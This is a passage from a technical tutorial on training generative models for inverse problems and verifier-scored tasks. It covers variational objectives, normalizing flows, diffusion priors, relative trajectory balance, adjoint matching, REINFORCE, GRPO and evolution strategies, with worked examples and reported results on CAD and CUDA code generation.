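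The divergence from the prior contains two terms, $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x \mid y)]$. The first again scores outputs one at a time, so it can't reward variety. The second is the negative of the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out $q$ is. Sun and Bouman note that this term prevents collapse to a single answer. They varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 on two-dimensional test distributions, and the learned distributions matched them best at a weight of 1, the value in the derivation.

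Most generators can produce samples but can't compute $q(x \mid y)$. Sun and Bouman therefore use a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns $z$ into $x$ and for which

$$\log q(x) = \log \pi(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right| ,$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the noise. The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes volume. If the outputs collapse, it goes to zero and the loss goes to infinity. The method needs no training images, because its prior can be a simple formula, but it fits a new network to each measurement. Sun and Bouman found their flow adequate for images of 32 by 32 pixels. When the posterior has separate peaks, a few samples land in the improbable region between them, because the flow stretches one continuous Gaussian over both.

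*Diffusion Prior-Based Amortized Variational Inference for Noisy Inverse Problems* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) trains one generator for all measurements, with a pretrained diffusion model as the prior. Because $\log q$ is unknown, the method, DAVI, trains a second network to estimate the gradient of the log density of the generator's outputs after noise is added. The difference between this gradient and the diffusion model's gives the direction for updating the generator. The noise makes the two distributions overlap, without which the divergence between them could be infinite.

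After training, DAVI produces a sample in one network run. Its objective needs no pairs, but its published training algorithm draws clean images, simulates measurements from them, and sometimes mixes part of the clean image into the generator's input. The experiments therefore don't show that the method would work from measurements alone. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) criticises such methods for relying on ground truth, which is often impractical to obtain in scientific imaging.

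Such a generator is also tied to the forward models it was trained with. In *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference*, Zheng, Hirtz and colleagues (2026) train a network only to speed up the inner steps of a sampler that still uses $f$ for every new measurement. This is slower than a single network run, but it can handle forward models that were absent from training, such as a new kind of blur.

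### Two numbers and a noisy sum

A case with an exact answer shows what each term does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.1. Suppose $y = 2$.

Write $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $d = x_1 - x_2$. Before the measurement, both have mean 0 and variance 2, and they are independent. The measurement is informative only about $s$. For Gaussians, the reciprocals of the variances add, so

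$$\operatorname{Var}(s \mid y) = \frac{1}{1/2 + 1/0.1} = \frac{1}{10.5} \approx 0.095, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s \mid y] = \frac{2/0.1}{10.5} \approx 1.905 .$$

The difference $d$ keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 2.

Now let the generator produce Gaussian outputs in which $s$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $d$ has mean $k$ and variance $w$, independently. Up to a constant, the variational objective is

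$$\frac{(2-m)^2 + v}{0.2} + \frac12\left[\frac{m^2 + v}{2} - \log v\right] + \frac12\left[\frac{k^2 + w}{2} - \log w\right].$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $m = 1.905$, $v = 0.095$, $k = 0$ and $w = 2$, which is exactly the posterior.

The round-trip loss is the first fraction without its denominator. It is smallest at $m = 2$ and $v = 0$, so minimizing it fits the noise in the sum, and it doesn't contain $k$ or $w$. A generator that always returns $(1, 1)$ has zero loss, and so does one that always returns $(5, -3)$. A user of the first generator would conclude that $x_1$ is exactly 1, but under the posterior $x_1$ has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.72, so its central 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 2.4.

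With the prior but not the entropy, the generator would certainly collapse. Without the logarithms, the objective increases with $w$, so it is smallest at $w = 0$. The generator would return $(0.95, 0.95)$ every time, which is the most probable pair but shows none of the uncertainty. The term $-\frac12\log w$ prevents this because it goes to infinity as $w$ goes to zero.

### Using a pretrained model as the prior

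Nobody can write a formula for the distribution of photographs or working programs. A diffusion model or language model trained on a large collection of them provides an approximation, which can serve as $p(x)$. The verifier then supplies a reward $r(x)$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(q \,\Vert\, p) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the pretrained model. To find the best $q$, define

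$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right].$$

Then $r(x)/\beta = \log p^{*}(x) - \log p(x) + \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \beta D(q \,\Vert\, p) = \beta \log Z - \beta D(q \,\Vert\, p^{*}) .$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p^{*}$. The optimum is therefore the pretrained distribution reweighted by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the reward is the negative round-trip error $-\lVert y - f(x)\rVert^2$ and $\beta = 2\sigma^2$, this is the posterior. So choosing the penalty weight amounts to assuming a noise level.

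With a pass/fail verifier, let $r = 1$ for a program that passes and $r = 0$ for one that fails. If 1% of the pretrained model's programs pass and $\beta = 0.1$, reweighting multiplies the probability of each passing program, relative to failing ones, by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and about 99.6% of the reweighted model's programs pass. The relative probabilities of any two passing programs stay the same, so the reweighted model keeps the variety of the pretrained model's correct solutions. It can't produce a solution that had zero probability under the pretrained model.

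A small $\beta$ can still remove variety when the scores differ only slightly. Suppose two equally common families of designs have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighted model returns them in a ratio of about 53 to 47. With $\beta = 0.001$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, even though the difference in reward may be smaller than the simulator's error.

### Training towards the reweighted distribution

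For a language model that generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the probability of a text is easy to compute, so the divergence penalty is easy to estimate. The penalty is harder to estimate for a diffusion model because many paths from noise can lead to the same $x$, and the probability of $x$ is an integral over all of them.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, avoid this integral by comparing whole paths. If a path $\tau$ ends at $x$, they require

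$$Z\, q(\tau) = e^{r(x)/\beta}\, p(\tau) .$$

When this holds for every path, summing over all paths that end at $x$ gives $Z q(x) = e^{r(x)/\beta} p(x)$, so $q$ is the reweighted distribution. The loss, called *relative trajectory balance* (RTB), is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the per-path equation, with $Z$ learned during training. It uses only the value of the reward, so $f$ need not be differentiable.

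In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues compared RTB with four other methods. The prior was a diffusion model of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and the reward was a classifier's log-probability for a chosen class. DPS and LGD-MC guide the pretrained model during generation, without further training. DDPO maximises the reward without a divergence penalty, and DPOK adds one at each generation step. FID measures the statistical distance between generated images and real images of the class, so lower is better.

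| Method | Mean log-probability of the class | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | −3.60 | 0.74 | 0.274 |
| LGD-MC | −3.10 | 0.74 | 0.274 |
| DDPO | −0.0003 | 1.77 | 0.158 |
| DPOK | −2.44 | 0.53 | 0.242 |
| RTB | −2.16 | 0.47 | 0.244 |

DDPO's images scored almost perfectly on the classifier, but they were the least varied and the least like real images of the class. RTB had the best FID, but its lead over DPOK is smaller than the variation between classes, so this table is stronger evidence for having a penalty than for RTB's way of applying it. RTB's mean log-probability of −2.16 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 12%, which suggests that it was still some way from its theoretical optimum. A few badly misclassified images could account for much of that gap.

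The same loss works for text. Venkatraman and colleagues used a diffusion language model to write the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. The reward was the probability another language model assigned to the final sentence. BLEU, measured against the original fourth sentence, was 0.025 with RTB and 0.014 for prompting with the surrounding text. Supervised training reached 0.031 but used 50,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for RTB.

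Later work applies RTB to both kinds of problem. *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025) uses the likelihood of a measurement as the weighting factor. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) uses RTB to search for high-scoring designs, and adds a local search and a filter to make better use of each evaluation.

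If the reward is differentiable, its gradient can guide each step of generation. But *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple KL penalty, applied separately for each starting noise, leads to the wrong distribution. Suppose a model has two equally likely starting points, one always leading to image A and the other to image B, and B's weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is nine times A's. The reweighted distribution should contain 90% B. But training changes only the steps after the start, and because those steps have no randomness, any change in the destination has an infinite penalty. The model therefore keeps producing 50% of each. Token-by-token language models don't have this problem because they don't start from a random noise vector.

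*Adjoint Matching* solves this by fine-tuning with so much noise in the early steps that the final $x$ is independent of the starting point.

1. Generate some samples with this noise schedule, and record their paths.
2. Calculate the gradient of the reward at the end of each path, and propagate it backwards through the pretrained model.
3. Train the new model by regression so that the change it makes to the pretrained model's step matches this signal.

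The backward pass is faster because it leaves out terms that average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that omitting these terms means the signal is not the true gradient during training, but the optimum is the same. After fine-tuning, the model can generate without the extra noise.

In *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025), Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues use adjoint matching when the data contain measurements but no answers. In one test, the model was pretrained on noisy pressure fields in a porous material, without the permeability that produced them. They first train a network to predict the permeability that best satisfies the flow equation. They then fine-tune the model to generate pressure and permeability together, using the equation's residual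 (the amount by which it fails to hold) as a negative reward. Fine-tuning took 20 gradient steps and less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

In a similar test with waves, fine-tuning cut the residual from 15 times that of a clean reference set to 4.3 times, and a measure of the distance between the generated and reference fields fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Generating the fields and the hidden parameters jointly worked better than adjoint matching on the fields alone, which reached 4.9 and 0.15. Both results measure agreement with the equation assumed in fine-tuning, which was deliberately chosen to differ from the one used for the pretraining data. In the porous-material test, increasing the weight on the reward lowered the residual but made the inferred permeabilities less varied.

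### Missing whole families of solutions

The direction of the divergence in the variational objective can also reduce variety. $D(q \,\Vert\, p)$ averages over the generator's own samples, so regions where $q$ is zero add nothing to it, however probable they are under $p$. If $q$ reproduces one part of the posterior perfectly and omits the rest, the divergence is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the posterior probability of the part it covers. Omitting a family of answers with 1% of the probability gives a divergence of 0.01, and omitting half gives 0.69.

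Covering the whole posterior is still the optimum, but training may not reach it. The gradient is computed from the generator's own samples, so it contains no information about a distant family of answers that those samples never reach. The tendency to settle on only some of the posterior's peaks, or *modes*, is called *mode-seeking*.

In the square-root example, let $f(x) = x^2$ and $y = 4$, with noise such that the posterior has two equal peaks at $2$ and $-2$, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the generator can produce only a single Gaussian, minimising $D(q \,\Vert\, p)$ places it on one root. Every sample is then approximately correct, but none are near the other root. The opposite divergence, $D(p \,\Vert\, q)$, averages over the posterior and becomes infinite if $q$ misses any part of it. Minimising it gives a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, which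 covers both roots, but only about 15% of its samples fall within 0.3 of either. A generator that can produce two peaks could minimise both divergences with the same distribution.

In a medical or scientific reconstruction, a generator that misses a family of solutions gives users false confidence, because its samples agree with one another and all fit the measurement. Testing the samples with $f$ can't reveal the omission. If samples $x$ from the prior are available, one can simulate measurements from them and count how often the generator's 90% intervals contain the true value.

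Training on paths from other sources can help the generator find missing modes, and Venkatraman and colleagues point out that RTB allows such training. One can take an $x$ known to be good, add noise to it step by step, reverse the resulting path and train on it, but such an $x$ has to be found first.

### Training on synthetic pairs

Synthetic pairs offer a way to train with the opposite divergence. Draw $x$ from the prior, simulate $y$ with noise, and train the generator to give that $x$ a high probability when it receives that $y$. The expected loss is

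$$-\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log q(x \mid y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_y\left[D\big(p(x \mid y) \,\Vert\, q(x \mid y)\big)\right] + \text{constant} .$$

In the example with two numbers, the difference between the numbers has a variance of 2 among pairs with $y$ near 2, and the generator has to account for all of these pairs. Unlike squared-error regression, this loss doesn't favour an average of the solutions if $q$ can have several peaks. It also needs no gradient from the simulator.

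Several of the networks that Ren and colleagues benchmark are trained on simulated pairs. One is a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted set of Gaussians. Wiecha and colleagues note that its designer must choose the maximum number of solutions in advance. Others use normalizing flows or variational autoencoders. Ren and colleagues found that the trained inverse models either missed some solutions or located them imprecisely, so a loss that penalises omissions didn't guarantee full coverage. Gradient descent through a surrogate from many random starting points was the most accurate method in nearly all their tests, but it took much longer per target.

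*An invertible generative model for forward and inverse problems* (Brune, Carioni and colleagues, 2025) uses paired examples to train one invertible network that simulates measurements in one direction and samples the posterior in the other. This suits applications that alternate between the two tasks, but it requires learning a forward model even when $f$ is already known.

A pretrained model can supply the samples of $x$ even when there is no archive of real ones. But if only one in a million of its programs satisfies a specification, a million simulated pairs will contain about one relevant example. The variational objective can concentrate training on that specification, although it also needs some signal from the verifier to get started.

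The two methods can also be used in sequence. *Faster Uncertainty Quantification for Inverse Problems with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2020) first trains a flow on many pairs, then fits the posterior for a new measurement using the known likelihood. The distribution learned in the first step can serve as a broad prior in the second, which uses the forward model to correct it for the new measurement.

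## Training when the simulator gives no gradient

Backpropagating through $f$ isn't possible for discrete outputs such as program text, or for the many simulators that return no derivative. These include compilers, interpreters and proof checkers. For example, the verifier built into the programming language Dafny either accepts code as meeting its formal specification or rejects it. In computer-aided design (CAD), a *geometry kernel* is the library that turns a list of drawing commands into a solid shape. In *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026) train a model to write such commands and note that neither running the code nor building the solid is differentiable. A closed-source engineering solver may use smooth equations internally, but its users can only submit a design and read the result.

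A pass/fail result removes the gradient even when everything else is smooth. Suppose the verifier in the earlier example, with $f(x) = x^2$ and $y = 4$, returns 1 if $x^2$ is within 0.1 of 4 and 0 otherwise. At $x = 1$ the squared error has a slope of −12, so gradient descent moves $x$ towards the root at 2. The pass/fail score is 0 at $x = 1$ and at nearby points such as $x = 1.01$, so its slope there is zero.

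### The score-function estimator

The generator's probabilities can change smoothly even if its outputs can't. Let $q_\theta(x \mid y)$ be the probability that the generator returns $x$ when it receives $y$, and let $r(x)$ be the verifier's score. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x q_\theta(x \mid y)\, r(x) .$$

The score of a given $x$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$,

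$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x q_\theta(x \mid y)\, r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid y) \,\right].$$

This is the *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE. To use it, one samples an $x$ from the generator, runs the simulator on it, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of $x$. Backpropagation goes through the generator only. For a language model, the log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway.

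The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a generator chooses between program A, with reward 101, and program B, with reward 100. It picks each half the time, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of picking A. The true gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (101 - 100) = 0.25$. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a single sample gives an estimate of 50.5 or −50. These average to 0.25, but reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient would take about 40,000 samples.

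Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward helps. The probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid y)\right] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, q_\theta(x \mid y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 ,$$

and replacing $r(x)$ with $r(x) - b$ leaves the average estimate unchanged for any $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled $x$. With $b = 100.5$ in the example, program A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and program B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. Every sample now gives the exact gradient. Real problems don't come out this neatly, but the average reward for a given $y$ is usually a good baseline.

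Even with a baseline, the simulator supplies only one number per output, so the score-function estimator applies the same weight to every token of a failed program, including those on correct lines. An adjoint solve, by contrast, gives a separate correction for each layer of a film.

### Group-relative updates

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several outputs for the same $y$ and uses their mean reward $\bar r$. Each output then gets a weight, called its *advantage*,

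$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a generator writes 16 programs for one specification and 2 of them pass. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. Each passing program has an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each failing one has $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The update raises the log-probability of the 2 passing programs and lowers that of the 14 failing ones. The advantages in each group add up to about 5.3 in absolute value, so the two groups have equal total weight in the update.

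The mean includes each program's own reward, which strictly speaking breaks the rule for baselines, but this only shrinks the average gradient by a factor of 15/16. Dividing by $s$ matters more because it changes the relative weight of different specifications. Without the division, a group with 1 pass in 16 has 23% of the total weight of a group with 8 passes; with it, 48%. The normalised update therefore no longer estimates the gradient of the average reward across specifications. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Joglekar and colleagues follow, leaves out the division.

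### When almost every sample fails

If no program in the group passes, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and training learns nothing from the 16 runs. At a pass rate of 0.001, the probability that a group of 16 contains at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016 .$$

So only 1.6% of groups are useful, or about one useful group per 1,000 simulator runs. Groups in which everything passes are just as uninformative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model dominated the updates.

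One remedy is a graded score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to Dafny code that builds but doesn't verify. The average reward rose quickly, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show that the generator got better at writing verified code. For example, if building earned half credit, a generator whose code always builds but never verifies would score 0.5, while one whose code verifies 40% of the time and otherwise doesn't build would score 0.4.

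A partial score also needs to measure progress towards the specification. *ConCAD* (2026) reports that rewarding CAD programs simply for running pushes the generator towards trivial shapes such as a cube. For GPU code, AutoTriton combines rewards based on running the code with checks on its structure, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

Some methods designed to give denser rewards still need the model to succeed occasionally. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested four methods on a path-finding task. The model reads the connections in a star-shaped graph with 10 branches of 10 nodes each and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Two of the methods score each intermediate step by completing the solution from there several times and counting the successes. If no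 attempt succeeds, every step scores zero. The model's final success rate was zero with all four methods, although each method could improve it on a smaller version of the task that it already solved about 20% of the time.

When Prakash and Buvanesh made half the training examples easier stars, with 5 branches of 5 nodes, ordinary reinforcement learning solved the large stars too. Other easy examples didn't help. With 2 branches of 5 nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With 5 branches of 2 nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Both strategies solve only the easy half of the data, so the training reward levelled off near 0.5. The easy tasks therefore have to require the same skill as the hard ones. The experiments cover only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one artificial task, so they don't show how to find suitable easy tasks in fields such as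 hardware design.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning raises the initial pass rate. Joglekar and colleagues chose the one of two supervised models that produced more valid code on their new drawings (96% compared with 65%). Supervised training needs some paired examples, but they can come from a different dataset than the one used for reinforcement learning.

The generator can also produce its own training examples. It samples many outputs, and those that pass the simulator's check are used as labelled examples. If rewards are 1 and 0 and the samples come from the current generator, the gradient equals the score-function estimate without a baseline, up to a constant factor. Failed outputs don't contribute to the gradient, so the generator is slower to rule out mistakes, but training is more stable.

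Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, needed this stability. They trained a language model to write code for graphics processors, and their first attempt collapsed after 17 training steps. They trace the collapse to the rarity of such code, which makes up less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The model therefore gave many of its own tokens tiny probabilities. Their training and sampling software rounded these differently, and the ratio between the two results, which PPO uses as a weight, fluctuated wildly. They solved the problem in three stages:

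1. Train the model by reinforcement learning to write a program in a single attempt.
2. Have it work through problems in many steps, keep the attempts with a positive reward and no obvious wasted effort, and retrain the original model on them.
3. Train the critic on the same kind of attempts before starting the main reinforcement learning run.

Training then stayed stable for at least 150 steps. But retraining on passing outputs still can't start from a pass rate of zero, because there would be nothing to train on.

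### Evolution strategies and learned surrogates

The score-function estimator tries out different outputs. *Evolution strategies* try out different generators. They add random noise to all the parameters, score each altered generator, and move the parameters towards the noise that scored well. If $R(\theta)$ is the score of a generator with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, then

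$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\right].$$

This method also uses the score-function estimator, but applies it to a distribution over parameters. It needs no backpropagation, which saves memory, and the generator doesn't have to be random or have a computable probability. However, it maximises the average score of copies of the generator with noise added to their parameters, which differs slightly from the score of the generator itself.

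The variance looks prohibitive. Suppose the score is linear in $n$ parameters with gradient $a$, and we subtract the score at $\theta$ as a baseline. Each estimate is then $(a^\top\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$, which has mean $a$ and total variance $(n+1)\lVert a\rVert^2$. Averaging over $N$ altered generators divides the variance by $N$, but for 7 billion parameters and $N = 30$, it is still more than 200 million times $\lVert a\rVert^2$.

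In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless fine-tuned models of this size with a population of 30. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. They leave the explanation open but suggest that only a few directions in parameter space may matter. If the score depends on only $k$ directions, noise in the others does not affect it, and the relevant variance is $(k+1)/N$ times the squared gradient.

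Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. All methods used the same number of evaluations. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the seven models. The GRPO results are for groups of 30.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
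| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The smallest model starts with the pass rate of 0.001 used above, so even a group of 30 outputs contains a pass only 3% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters directly may create better models to continue from, which sampling more outputs from a weak model can't do. In most cases, evolution strategies matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the evaluations. On another task, which rewarded short answers, the final reward from evolution strategies also varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

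Qiu and colleagues invented the method and ran these comparisons themselves, and the accuracy results come from one task. However, they tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model and used the same setting for their own method across all models.

Pass/fail scores can also stall evolution strategies, because two altered generators may pass the same number of tests. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the probability of such a tie from the model's accuracy, the batch size and the correlation between the two sets of answers. Their formula matched measurements on grade-school mathematics problems with a mean error of 0.02. They found that normalising the scores can by itself make a population of two fail. With two members, the normalised scores are +1 and −1 unless they tie, so a negligible difference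 moves the parameters as much as a large one.

A learned surrogate avoids this noise by supplying an ordinary gradient, but only for outputs that can vary smoothly.

| | Score function | Evolution strategies | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator calls | New ones for every update | New ones for every update | Mostly before training |
| Variance | High, especially for long outputs | High, grows with the number of parameters that matter | Low |
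| Bias | None, apart from normalisation | Small, from averaging over noisy generators | The surrogate's own errors |
| Main requirement | Outputs with a computable probability | A score | Smoothly varying outputs |

Liu and colleagues simulated 500,000 films to train their surrogate, and could then train the generator for as long as they liked without more simulations. Joglekar and colleagues ran about 110,000 CAD programs, 8 for each of 6,900 drawings in each of two passes through the data, and would need new runs to train another generator. Because the problems are different, we can't tell from these totals which method needs fewer runs in general.

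More simulator calls average out the noise in a score-function estimate, but more training doesn't remove a surrogate's errors, which a later section examines.

### Verifiable rewards and answer keys

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* usually means training a language model on scores that a program can compute. It is a case of round-trip training when the score compares $f(x)$ with the $y$ that the generator received. In programming, $y$ is the specification, $x$ is the program and $f$ is execution. In Countdown, $y$ might be the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 with the target 950, $x$ is an arithmetic expression, and $f$ evaluates it. The answer $100 \times (6 + 3) + 50$ passes because it equals 950. In formal mathematics, $y$ is the statement to prove, $x$ is a proof, and the checker confirms that $x$ proves $y$. In all three cases, someone can pose a new problem without knowing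 a solution.

Checking against a stored answer compares $x$ with a known $x^{*}$ and involves no forward model, even if the reward is still 1 or 0 and the update is the same. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) reward a model when its solution to a mathematics problem agrees with a reference answer. That answer is a label, because somebody had to solve the problem first. The label contains only the final answer and not the reasoning, so reinforcement learning is still useful.

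Some systems combine simulator feedback with paired examples. *RA-CAD* (2026) runs each CAD program and compares the resulting shape with the true one, but it also needs paired examples because part of its reward measures how closely the commands match those of a reference program.

*VeriInteresting* (2026) explains that simulating a circuit written in the hardware language Verilog tests only a limited set of inputs, whereas formal equivalence checking covers all of them but needs a trusted reference design. If the task is to design a new circuit, that reference is the missing answer, so it amounts to a label. If the task is to make an existing circuit smaller or faster, the existing circuit serves as the specification, and no example of the improved version is needed.

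### CAD programs scored by a geometry kernel

SPIRAL, a 2018 DeepMind system, was an early example of training with a graphics program in the loop. It used reinforcement learning to learn to draw images by sending commands to painting software that provided no gradient.

Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *cadrille*, do something similar for engineering parts. Their generator is a language model with 2 billion parameters that can also read images. It takes four views of an object, or 256 points on its surface, and writes a Python program that builds the object. They first trained it on about a million automatically generated programs paired with their shapes. They then used reinforcement learning on human-designed shapes from two collections, DeepCAD and Fusion 360, without any matching programs.

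The reward is ten times the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the volume the generated and true solids share divided by the volume they cover together. A program that produces no valid solid gets −10. To focus on difficult shapes, Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues used only those on which the supervised model's average reward over three attempts was below 7.5. From each group of samples, they trained only on those with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

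The table shows results from images, with IoU in percent and the percentage of invalid programs in brackets. CC3D contains real scanned objects and wasn't in the training data.

| Training | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | CC3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, generated programs | 86.1 (1.5) | 77.6 (3.2) | 56.1 (7.7) |
| Supervised, with DeepCAD programs added | 85.6 (0.6) | 75.2 (2.6) | 53.1 (6.0) |
| Preferences among stored samples | 86.9 (1.8) | 78.5 (1.7) | 56.0 (3.9) |
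| Reinforcement learning with new samples | 92.2 (0.0) | 84.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (0.1) |

Adding DeepCAD's own programs to supervised training made the generated shapes worse, even on DeepCAD. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues attribute this to the two collections using different commands. Thin-film training examples that followed different rules conflicted in a similar way. A reward based on the finished shape avoids this conflict because it doesn't depend on which commands produced the shape.

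The method in the third row samples five programs per shape before training, then trains the generator to prefer the better program in each pair. The generator can't learn from any program better than the best of those five. Sampling new programs throughout training removes that limit and accounts for most of the improvement.

Reinforcement learning improved cadrille's single attempts much more than its best of ten. Given point clouds of CC3D objects, the trained model reached an IoU of 67.9% in one attempt, compared with 60.5% for CAD-Recode, an earlier supervised model about as good as the one cadrille started from. Taking the best of ten attempts, cadrille reached 74.7% and CAD-Recode 74.2%. Training seems mainly to have made the model produce good programs more often, as one would expect from reweighting a pretrained distribution.

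In *cadrille*, the generator receives four pictures, but the reward compares its solid with the full three-dimensional shape, so the training data must contain that shape. A strict round trip would instead render four pictures of the generated solid and compare them with the originals.

Joglekar and colleagues used the full shape in the same way for engineering drawings. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepCAD programs, then trained it on Fusion 360 shapes using groups of 8 and no reference programs. On 100 test drawings, IoU rose from 0.370 to 0.560, and all the generated programs were valid. IoU was only 0.300 on drawings of the same 100 parts with dimensions added by hand, so the generator was sensitive to the style of its input.

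They also tried a strict round trip without any training. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, wrote a program, software drew the resulting part, and the model compared that drawing with the original and revised its program. This raised its IoU on the Fusion 360 drawings from 0.735 to 0.817. GPT-5.5 was better than the small trained model even before revision, but the round trip requires several calls to a commercial system for each drawing.

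*CADENA* (2026) compares a reward based on IoU alone with one that also penalizes moving away from the starting model. On samples of three CAD collections, adding the penalty improved average IoU and reduced invalid programs, but slightly increased the median distance between the generated and true surfaces on all three.

### GPU code scored by execution

In programming for graphics processors, a *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Dai and colleagues train a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The specification $y$ is an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and $x$ is a kernel that should compute the same thing faster. To score the kernel, a program runs both on five random inputs, compares the results and measures the time.

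The reward has four levels:

- −1 if the results are wrong
- 1 if they are right but the kernel isn't more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 2 if it is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's automatic optimiser, `torch.compile`

Dai and colleagues chose levels instead of the measured speed-up because some operations are much easier to accelerate than others, and a few extreme values would otherwise dominate training.

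Good CUDA code is scarce, but specifications are easy to produce. Dai and colleagues collected operations from PyTorch and another library and had a language model chain up to five together into each specification. They removed specifications that were random, trivial or too similar to the test problems, which left 6,000. The generator can compile, time and revise its code over as many as 200 steps before final scoring, so it uses the simulator's output while writing as well as for training.

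On KernelBench, a set of 250 test problems, the trained model did much better than Seed1.6, the model it was trained from. The speed in the table is a geometric mean relative to `torch.compile`.

| | Correct | Faster than `torch.compile` | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| All problems, after training | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Hardest 50, before training | 42.0% | 2.0% | 0.40× |
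| Hardest 50, after training | 94.0% | 90.0% | 1.52× |

The starting model already wrote correct kernels for most problems, so it often earned the reward for correctness. The reward for speed was sparse, at least on the hardest problems, where only 2% of the model's kernels beat the optimiser. The graded reward gave the model a signal to learn from before its kernels were that fast.

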